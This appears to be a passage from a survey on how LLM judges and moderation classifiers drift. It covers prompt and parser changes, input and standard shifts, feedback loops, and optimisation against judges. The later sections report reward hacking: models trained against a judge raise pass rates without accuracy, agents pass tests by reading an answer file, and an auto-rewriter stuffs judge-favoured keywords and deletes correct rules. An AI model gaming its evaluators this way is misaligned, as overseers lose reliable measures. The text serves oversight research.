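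A format change can also be fairly harmless. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a Qwen3.5 judge gave the same verdict on 92% of 300 conversations after its output format changed from a verdict inside tags to a structured record with the reasoning first. Some of the remaining differences could be random variation between runs.

The largest swing appears in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper by Yuchen Zhu at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Three models wrote answers that had to have three sections, and each model scored the other two models' answers out of 10. The judges found a broken format in 8 of 48 cases when the writing prompt stated the format, and in 34 of 48 when the prompt left it implicit. The mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. These failures are in the answers, so the edit to the writing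 prompt, rather than to the judges' own, shifted the judges' input.

Zhu then kept the answers and changed the judge's prompt. In one slice, ChatGPT scored eight Gemini answers written under the implicit prompt. With the first version of the judge prompt, it found a broken format in all eight and gave them a mean score of 0. With the second version, it found no broken formats and the mean was 8. With the third, the mean was 10. An edit to the judge's prompt can therefore move the same text from the bottom of the scale to the top, though eight answers are too few to show how often this happens. The full set of 48 cases, made up of six slices of eight, is also small, and it probably covers only 24 different texts because two judges scored each model's answers.

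### Replies that the code misreads

Code can misread a verdict even when the verdict is right. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the code searched each reply for the word "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Since the second word contains the first, the code recorded 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones. The experimenters noticed because a very small model appeared to answer every trivia question correctly, but a bug that misread one reply in twenty would have been much harder to spot.

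More careful code uses several rules to find the verdict. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026) tries six in order, starting with a boxed verdict and ending with the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. The first rule extracts most verdicts when the token limit is 8,192, but the looser rules extract most of them when it is 10, so changing the limit also changes how the code reads the verdict.

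Parsing rules matter most when a reply has no clear verdict line. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) had three language models read the verdicts in other models' saved analyses of code. Where a verdict line existed, their readings typically matched it on 97% or more of replies. On three output formats that the original parser could not handle, a more tolerant reading changed the final score by 0.03 to 0.10.

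A team also needs a rule for replies that yield no verdict. Leaving them out is common, but it can bias the result if some kinds of item fail more often than others. *AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages in a conversation bias a judge, excluded the 7.09% of replies that its code could not read. The measured effect was −0.17, but it could have been anywhere from −0.025 to −0.32, depending on the missing verdicts. When Weng and colleagues left out malformed replies, they found that equivalent rewrites changed 7.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts beyond rerun noise. The figure rose to 26.6% when they counted each malformed reply as a change.

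Counting parsing errors does not catch every missing verdict. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes judges that returned valid but empty records, which the code parsed without an error.

### Token limits and default scores

A verdict can also go missing when the judge is a reasoning model. These models generate hidden reasoning before the visible reply, and both count towards the limit on output tokens. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the reply is empty, and the code may fill in a default score.

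Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured this by asking models to rate the safety risk of a prompt from 0 to 1 and to reply with only a number. For OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, the chance of a valid score on a harmless prompt followed the curve

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.173 (T − 46))),

where T is the token limit. Half the scores are valid at 46 tokens. On this curve, cutting the limit from 60 tokens to 40 would lower the valid share from 92% to 26%. At 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores for 100 prompts, half of them harmless. At 500 tokens, each returned at least 99.

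Leong's code had recorded empty replies as 1.0, the highest risk. In a first screening with a 16-token limit, 12 of 31 models therefore seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous, and Leong first suspected a side effect of their training. With a limit of at least 200 tokens, nine of the 12 gave harmless prompts an average score of 0. The opposite default would have been worse for safety, because a pipeline that treats empty replies as "safe" lets through every prompt that gets one. A team could introduce this fault by replacing an ordinary model with a reasoning model and keeping the old token limit.

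Replies can lack a readable verdict even when the token limit is high. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) set a limit of 4,096 tokens, and about 24% of one Gemini judge's replies had no readable verdict, apparently because the model got stuck repeating itself. A very small allowance for reasoning probably contributed. When Ayyagari made the service enforce a fixed structure for the reply, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid. However, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports failure rates below 3% for each of seven judges without such enforcement.

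### Testing and recording an edit

Zhu recommends treating a prompt edit like a software migration, with a small trial first and agreed conditions for undoing it. For a judge, the procedure could look like this:

1. Pin the model version and give the whole configuration one version number. It should cover the prompt, examples, decoding settings, token limit, parser, threshold, and the rules for ties and unreadable replies.
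2. Store that number with every verdict, together with the raw reply and a note of whether the parser could read it. Edits made by automatic prompt-repair tools need the same record.
3. Before releasing an edit, run the old and new judges side by side on the same saved outputs, and run each of them twice.
4. Report the flip rate, the direction of the flips, the change in the average score and the share of unreadable replies.
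5. Start a new series of scores after the release.

The version number should stay out of the prompt. When Weng and colleagues added version tags and audit timestamps to a policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe.

*MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that logs the judge's identity on every run. Raw replies are worth logging too. In the debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, accuracy appeared to rise by as much as 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. Without a log of the unreadable replies, nobody can tell how much of that rise came from the debate.

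The two runs in step 3 measure the noise. With D for the flip rate between two runs, Yorke's estimate of the effect of an edit is

excess = D(old, new) − ½ [D(old, old) + D(new, new)].

| Edit to Yorke's judge | Change in average score | D(old, new) | D(old, old) | D(new, new) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first in the criteria | −0.49 | 26.9% | 21.2% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Ask for the label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 21.2% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |

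The first edit barely changed the average, so a dashboard would not have shown it. The label-only judge was far more consistent with itself than the old one, which shows that consistency does not prove a judge is better.

Testing an edit to a parser or threshold requires no new model calls, because the team can apply the old and new rules to the same saved replies. The comparison has no random noise, so every changed verdict comes from the edit.

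Scores from different judge versions should not be averaged together. If a dashboard combined equal numbers of scores from Zhu's first and third judge prompts, it would show a mean of 5 for answers that one prompt scored 0 and the other scored 10. A team that needs a continuous chart can re-score a sample of old outputs with the new judge.

### What pinning cannot prevent

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, and the service reported the same model version throughout. Between two runs, 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts still changed, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Most of this noise cancels out in averages, and the main judge put the same models in its top three and top five every time. But if a platform uses a single call to decide whether to block someone's post, the noise can change the decision.

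A platform can also interrupt a comparison by withdrawing a pinned version. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older release, but the platform withdrew the older release during the study. A team can't run its old judge after a withdrawal, so it should save repeated runs on a fixed set of outputs while the version is still available.

Nor does pinning protect a judge against input shift or standard change.

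## Changes in the material judged and in the standard applied

An overseer can drift even if its model, prompt, threshold and code all stay the same. The mix of items it judges can change (input shift), or the correct verdict for a given item can change (standard change).

### A changed share of harmful items

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts a day and its spam classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. A spam campaign ends, and the share of posts that are spam falls from 10% to 1%.

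| | At 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful posts flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 450 | 495 |
| All flags | 1,350 | 585 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

The share of flags that reviewers find mistaken has risen from one in three to more than five in six, though the classifier has not changed. To return to 67% precision, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.45%, one eleventh of the current rate.

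The number of flags is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write the relation as

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

In the example, harmful posts fell by 90% but flags fell by only 57%, because most of the remaining flags are mistakes.

Prevalence can even determine which of two judges looks better. Collot and colleagues compared judge A (recall 0.76, false-positive rate 0.15) with judge B (0.57 and 0.08) on a labelled set with 8.3% violations. B had the higher F1, but if half the set had been violations, the same rates would have given A an F1 of 0.80 and B 0.69. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items passed, because it does not depend on prevalence. But balanced accuracy can still change if the mix of harms changes. For example, if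 easily caught spam disappears and the remaining harassment is harder to catch, recall falls.

### New topics, slang and languages

A classifier learns which words usually go with which labels, and those associations go out of date. "Gammon" used to mean ham and is now also a British political insult. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) points out that such changes cause both missed hate speech and false flags. According to *HALTT* (2026), studies consistently find that hate-speech classifiers do much worse on text written long before or after their training data.

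Scores varied by year in two recent tests, but class prevalence may explain much of the variation. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. F1 on the hateful class fell for 15 of them, including GPT-4o, which dropped from 0.76 to 0.60. The models' training data ran to 2021 or later, so most of the posts were written before the training data ended.

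The share of hateful posts also seems to have fallen. The model FLAN-T5-small identified none of the hateful posts. If it labelled every post harmless, its F1 on the harmless class is 2q / (1 + q), where q is the share of harmless posts. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 then imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample to 29%. On that estimate, GPT-4o identified roughly 80% of hateful posts in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. The lower share of hateful posts would then explain most of GPT-4o's fall in F1, and worse judgement only a small part.

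Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 10,000 Persian tweets for *ParsHate*, 1,000 for each year from 2013 to 2022. A Llama 3 classifier trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 of 88 on tweets from 2022 and 58 on those from 2013. This tests the classifier backwards in time. The mismatch in dates explains only part of the gap, since GPT-5, with no special training, scored 91 for 2022 and 60 for 2013. Training Llama 3 on every year also raised its 2013 score only to 64.

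Bokaei and colleagues suggest that the early tweets are harder because their vocabulary is more varied. The prevalence of hate probably matters too. They report that hate rose from 5.90% in 2013, the earliest year, to a peak of 15.61%, but these figures can't be yearly rates because 31% of the whole dataset is hateful. If they are each year's share of all the hateful tweets, about 18% of the tweets from 2013 were hateful, compared with 48% in the peak year.

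Their results on coded language are easier to interpret. Coded tweets, which express hate without slurs or open hostility, for example through a historical allusion, made up 7% of the hateful tweets. The Llama 3 classifier trained on all years caught 3.7% of the coded tweets and 79% of hateful tweets overall. This implies that it caught about 85% of the explicit ones. If users learned to avoid slurs and the coded share rose to 30%, the same classifier's recall would fall to about 61%.

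New words can change a verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word of the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its label on 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. OpenAI's moderation service gave every sentence the same label, so its labels never changed.

A platform that expands into a new language may face a larger shift. Llama 3 had an F1 of 50 on the Persian tweets before training on Persian examples and 79 after. Some of that gain may come from learning how these annotators define hate.

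### New kinds of harm

Moderation used to mostly mean finding slurs and insults. Platforms now also deal with scams, impersonation and coordinated manipulation, as Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. A classifier trained only to detect insults would probably miss a politely worded scam.

The mix of harms can also change while most of the text looks the same. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection of public comments on news sites, and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. The share of these comments that attacked people for their identity was 3.3 percentage points higher than in the reference data. Toxic comments that the classifier missed rose from 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments, but the average toxicity score changed by less than 0.001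 and the share of comments flagged fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

Their measure of change in the text was 0.08, far below the alarm level of 0.30, which may have been too high. When Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, the measure reached only 0.28. Recall on DynaHate was 71%, although they had set the classifier's threshold to reach 85% on the original data. On the 2017 comments, the only monitors that raised an alarm used human labels, which a live platform would rarely have in time.

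### A new model producing the answers

The answers an LLM judge grades also change when a developer replaces the model that writes them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct answer to a mathematics problem from a pair written by the same model. They trained some judges on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%.

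All nine judges trained on older answers (three base models, each with three training methods) were less accurate on newer ones. Unfamiliarity seems to account for part of the loss, because judges trained on newer answers also did worse on older answers than on newer ones, with one exception. Better models making subtler mistakes could also contribute. Retraining on newer answers always helped. The largest gain was 7.6 percentage points, for a 24-billion-parameter judge trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of good and bad outputs.

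The retrained judges were nearly as accurate on older answers as the judges they replaced, and sometimes more accurate. Almost every judge also did worse on questions it had not seen in training, even when the answers came from familiar models. Singh and colleagues tested only specially trained judges, so judges that rely on a prompt may respond differently.

### PromptOps: updating the prompt as the material changes

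Kleinkop and colleagues tested whether a judge can keep up with changing material if a stronger model repeatedly revises its prompt. They used FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English conversations with shop chatbots, which people scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. In each run, one of two judges, GPT-5.4-nano or a compressed Gemma 4, judged 500 turns in sequence, and the system received the human score after each turn. After turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, the system could use the scores so far to revise the prompt by rewriting the instructions or rubric, adding examples, or both.

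To create drift, the researchers abruptly changed the distribution of human scores after turn 214. They did this in three ways, called Low–First, Split and Easy, and tried six revision methods on each judge. The table gives the GPT judge's median error (the average distance from the human score). The revised prompt was made by running SIMBA, which adds rules and examples, and then rewriting the rubric. The figures for the original prompt are estimates calculated from the reported percentage improvements.

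| Stream | Prompt | Before the shift (turns 164–214) | After the shift (215–265) | End (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low–First | original | about 0.84 | about 0.62 | about 0.71 |
| Low–First | revised | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Split | original | about 0.82 | about 0.63 | about 0.61 |
| Split | revised | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Easy | original | about 0.48 | about 0.76 | about 0.83 |
| Easy | revised | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

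The original prompt got worse only on the Easy streams. On the other two, its error fell after the shift, presumably because scores it handled badly became rarer. An input shift can therefore make an unchanged judge look better.

On the Low–First and Split streams, the shift instead increased the revised prompts' error. The prompts had apparently become specialised to the earlier scores, though Kleinkop and colleagues did not establish the cause. A method that rewrote only the rubric did worst. Its error on the Split streams rose from 0.36 to 1.10, then to 1.33 after the next scheduled revision, about twice the original prompt's error.

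This delay may be due to how the system chose between prompts. It tested candidates on the batch before the most recent one, so at turn 265 it was still choosing by results on turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. After the final revision, the same method's error fell to 0.44.

By the end, all twelve combinations of judge and method had a lower error than the original prompt, but most had not regained the advantage they held before the shift. With Gemma as the judge, SIMBA alone did best on the Low–First streams, where its error rose from 0.35 to 0.58 and then fell to 0.47.

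In a smaller test on the Low–First streams, revising the GPT judge's prompt sooner reduced error but took more revisions. The system revised the prompt whenever the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4. Error over the whole run fell from 0.53 to 0.47 with rubric rewriting, and from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA, a method that evolves the instructions.

All of this depends on quick and accurate feedback. The system got a human score immediately after every turn, whereas Netflix's raters check only a tiny fraction of the notes. The original prompt was also easy to improve on because it covered only bias and instructed the judge to score each response "relative to the others", although the judge saw one response at a time. The experiment still shows that revising a judge's prompt can produce a worse judge than leaving the prompt alone.

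### Policy revisions and changing norms

The standard changes most visibly when a platform rewrites its policy. A trained classifier has learned the old policy from its training labels, so it needs new data and retraining whenever the policy changes, as *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) notes. A team can give a prompted judge the new policy the same day, but the judge may not follow it. In a test on 1,000 health conversations described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, experimenters reversed the meaning of the grading criterion but kept the answers the same. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty. Weng and colleagues found a larger effect when they switched from a strict to a lenient policy.

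Norms about what is offensive change without a date or document to mark the change. Some terms for Asian communities became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic, and groups sometimes reclaim slurs that others used against them. Di Bonaventura and colleagues did not try to separate changes in norms from new topics and new word meanings, because the three tend to happen together.

### Graders who refine their criteria

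The people who define the standard may also change their minds as they apply it. *Who Validates the Validators?*, which introduced the term "criteria drift", describes sessions in which nine practitioners graded a model's outputs to build automatic checks. The model's task was to extract the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns.

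One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Such labels look reliable but no longer match what the grader wants. Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. The paper argues that they might not, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see, and new outputs keep coming.

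In the later study *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 63 researchers at Duke University rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall shift. Individual ratings were much less stable, and a single researcher's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded noise. The weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed the same.

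This is better evidence of noisy grading than of a changing standard, despite the paper's title. Averaging many grades largely cancels out noise, but not a real change in the standard. The apparent gain from tuning the idea generator to the first round of ratings also disappeared once the experimenters corrected for the change in the repeated idea's rating, but that correction relies on the same uncertain 0.44. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also reports that graders' evaluations drifted over three rounds, and that graders tended to reward long answers with many references.

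### Why inputs and scores cannot reveal a standard change

A monitor without labels receives the items x and the overseer's outputs, including any raw scores. The distribution of these data depends only on the mix of items, P(x), and on the overseer. If only the standard, P(y|x), changes, this distribution stays the same, so any statistical test is as likely to raise an alarm after the change as before it.

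In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, a classifier flagged 80 of the 100 harmful posts and 198 harmless ones. If a new policy prohibits a type of joke found in 100 of the harmless posts that the classifier passed, there are now 200 harmful posts, and recall drops from 80% to 40%. The text, the scores and the 278 flags stay the same, so monitoring them would not reveal the drop. Precision also stays at 29%, so reviewers who check only flagged posts would not notice it either.

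Tests for shifted scores could raise an alarm if users responded to the new policy by posting different jokes, but the alarm would be evidence of an input shift. Measuring the loss of recall requires new labels from people who apply the current standard, including labels for posts that the classifier did not flag. Re-scoring old items against their original labels would not reveal the loss, because those labels record the old standard.

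## Feedback loops between a judge and what it judges

A judge's own verdicts can also cause drift. They influence which items people review, which outputs a product keeps and how users write, and so they shape the data the judge later evaluates or learns from.

### Reviewing only what the classifier flags

A platform that can't review everything often reviews only what its classifier flags, and then trains the next version on the reviewers' labels. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. The core difficulty, according to D'Amour (2025) in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for evaluating a decision system come from the same system that people hope to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares the problem to verification bias in medicine, where a diagnostic tool's measured accuracy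 can be wrong because doctors order the definitive test only for some patients.

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 items a week, of which 500 are harmful. It flags 450 of the harmful items and 5% of the harmless ones. Then 200 investment scams, a kind of harm new to the classifier, replace 200 of the harmless items, and it flags none of the scams.

| | Before the scams | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 500 | 700 |
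| Harmful items flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Harmless items flagged | 475 | 465 |
| Precision | 48.6% | 49.2% |
| Recall | 90% | 64% |

The reviewers see ten fewer flags and slightly higher precision. Retraining doesn't help, because none of the 915 items they labelled is a scam. If the team also adds unflagged items to the training data as harmless examples, the next version learns to let scams through.

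In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model that labelled job postings was almost always right when it chose "remote", but it missed some remote jobs.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a single retraining on selective labels can move a model as far as possible from the right answer. In a lending version of the paper's example, all applicants would repay, but the lender sees repayment records only for those it accepts. The model has one adjustable number, which raises the scores of a smaller group (10% of applicants) and lowers the scores of the larger group by the same amount. With records for everyone, the best setting would be zero. But if the number starts above zero, the lender accepts only the smaller group, sees that all of them repay, and raises the number to its maximum when it retrains. The lender then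 never lends to the larger group, so it never gets the repayment records that would reveal the error.

Choosing items for review by their similarity to known violations may strengthen the loop. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) describes a system that uses labeled images to help select similar images for the next round of review. This finds similar violations efficiently, but an ad unlike any earlier violation has to be selected for another reason, such as its advertiser's resemblance to known offenders.

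Reviewing a random sample of unflagged items breaks the loop. In the scam example, 50 of the 9,075 unflagged items are harmful before the scams arrive, and 250 of 9,085 are harmful afterwards. A random sample of 500 would contain about 3 harmful items before and about 14 after. About 11 of those 14 would be scams, which the team could use as training examples.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at Pinterest, where a model screens images for low quality. People review the images that the model escalates, and auditors check a sample of those it passes. To estimate the miss rate, the team weights each audited image by one over its chance of selection. If auditors check 1 in 100 passed images, each bad one they find counts as 100.

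Gao and colleagues also replayed six months of data, retraining the model every month. When training examples were drawn at random to match normal traffic, the model would have passed an average of 17.73% of the low-quality images because they scored in the lower half. Adding more recent and borderline examples, while keeping the mix close to normal traffic, cut this to 13.29%. Both versions learned from reviews and audits, so the comparison doesn't show how much the audits helped.

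### Optimising against a judge

A judge can also become less accurate because a developer uses its score as a target. The developer might train a model's weights, edit the model's prompt, or pick the highest-scoring of several outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods. The judge stays the same, but the outputs shift towards mistakes that it doesn't catch, so accuracy figures from before the optimisation may no longer apply.

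Even a retry rule like Netflix's, which allows three new drafts, creates some of this pressure. Suppose a judge passes 20% of bad notes, and the writing model produces four bad drafts in a row. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the judge passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on programming problems. With one solution per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the share of solutions that passed hidden tests. When the judge could choose among 16 solutions, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

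Training produced a similar gap. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy was still about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate stayed flat and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

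Zhou had deliberately restricted the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, which left a lot of room for error. If a is the model's accuracy, w the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and r the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)w − ar.

The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − a. When the model could reason step by step and started with an accuracy of 76% to 88%, the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

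Adding judges from other model families did not solve the problem. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three agreed passed 44% of wrong answers before the second round of training and 65% after it. Making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the given one did work. On 128 questions, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers with this method, compared with 72% when the prompt told it to recompute the result. The method requires a judge that can solve the question itself, which this one could do 93% of the time. It is harder to apply to a recommendation note or a moderation decision, where there may be no single answer to write down.

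Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether better judges resist hacking for longer. Wang used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, with rewards from a fixed judge that was not given the correct answers. The table gives results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) on 200 problems not used in training. AUC measures how well the judge initially told correct answers from wrong ones.

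| Source of reward | Judge's AUC | Answers accepted, start → end | Accuracy, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Correct answers | – | – | 33% → 32% |

Accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge. Judges with a higher AUC tended to accept fewer wrong answers by the end, but even Qwen2.5 7B accepted about half of them. One wrong answer it accepted had every step right except the final sum, which gave 31 pictures instead of 41.

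In the last row of the table, rewarding correct answers didn't detectably help the smaller model either, so the judge didn't cause its failure to improve, although weak judges probably did cause the steep falls. The larger model gained 5.4 points from correct-answer rewards, but nothing comparable from any judge.

Editing prompts can have the same effect without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote the prompts of agents that review contracts. The system detected that the judge favoured certain keywords, and it rewrote an agent's prompt to require them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying defects. In another case, a software bug had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system deleted the agent's correct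 rules on tax clauses to match the label.

Developers can detect this with a test that the optimiser never sees, such as Zhou's hidden answers or a frozen set of held-out cases. Wahi also recommends planting a "canary", a case that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a badly written test case that required an agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed all 47 cases in the set, including this one, because they had found a file containing the expected answers. Without file access, they passed 68.1% of the cases.

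### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A hidden test helps only if it measures what the optimisation might damage. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes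 OpenAI's first account, in which the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before launch, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to please users would likely do well. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response.

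The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. The testers' doubts were useful because they didn't depend on the ratings.

### Users who adapt to the filter

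Users can also learn what a filter blocks and change what they post. In the previous section, the classifier almost never caught coded language in Persian tweets, so users could gain a lot by adopting it. Reviewers who see only flagged posts never label the ones that evade the filter.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change the data they predict. Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of items that arrives once the model is in use. Retraining on current data then means

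θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- Small changes in the parameters or the data change the slope of the loss only a little. The constant β limits how much.
- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ.
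- The data do not respond too strongly. Moving the parameters by a distance d moves the data by at most εd, and ε is less than γ/β.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If β = 2, γ = 1 and ε = 0.25, each retraining at least halves the distance, and ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth of its initial value. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

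One of their counterexamples resembles a problem in moderation. Suppose spammers use a code word only while the filter lets it through. The filter learns to block the word, and the spammers drop it. The next training set contains no spam with that word, so the new filter lets it through, and the spammers return. In the mathematical version, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever as the model is retrained.

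The condition on ε is hardest to meet where evasion takes little effort. In a simulation of credit scoring, Perdomo and colleagues had loan applicants change their financial details to get a better score, with larger changes taking more effort. The less effort a given change took, the larger ε became. Respelling a slur takes much less effort than opening or closing a credit line.

The theory only roughly describes real filters. It assumes that a given model always produces the same data, but users remember the tricks they have learned. It also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

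A stable model may also be a bad one. If users respond only weakly to the model, the stable model is close to the best one. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible loss on the data that results from deploying it. So a team can't conclude that its filter works just because retraining no longer changes it.

Keeping old data can help break the cycle. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier versions as well as the current one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on current data alone. In the alternating example, a model trained on every round so far would approach ½, the best possible prediction. For a spam filter, this means keeping examples of a trick after spammers have stopped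 using it. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another option, adding a penalty that limits how much the model can change in each retraining.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also share an origin with the model it grades, most simply by belonging to the same model family. The resulting bias is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families answered 194 prompts. A different model from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

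Every model family did better with its own judge than with the others. Yi's answers, for example, won 49.7% of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the other judges, counting ties as half a win. The advantage ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The more obvious method is to compare how a judge rates its own family with how it rates the rest. That would have put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

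Familiarity may explain part of the effect. The judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of their own family's text, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce it.

Other studies have found mixed evidence that judges favour their own outputs or those of their model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of such favouritism. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that can handle images as well as text and found that every one favoured its own outputs.

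If a team replaces its judge with one from the same family as its product, the product's win rate could therefore rise by several points with no change in quality. Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. A panel from several families weakens the preference, but Zhou's panel shows that judges from different families can still make the same mistakes.

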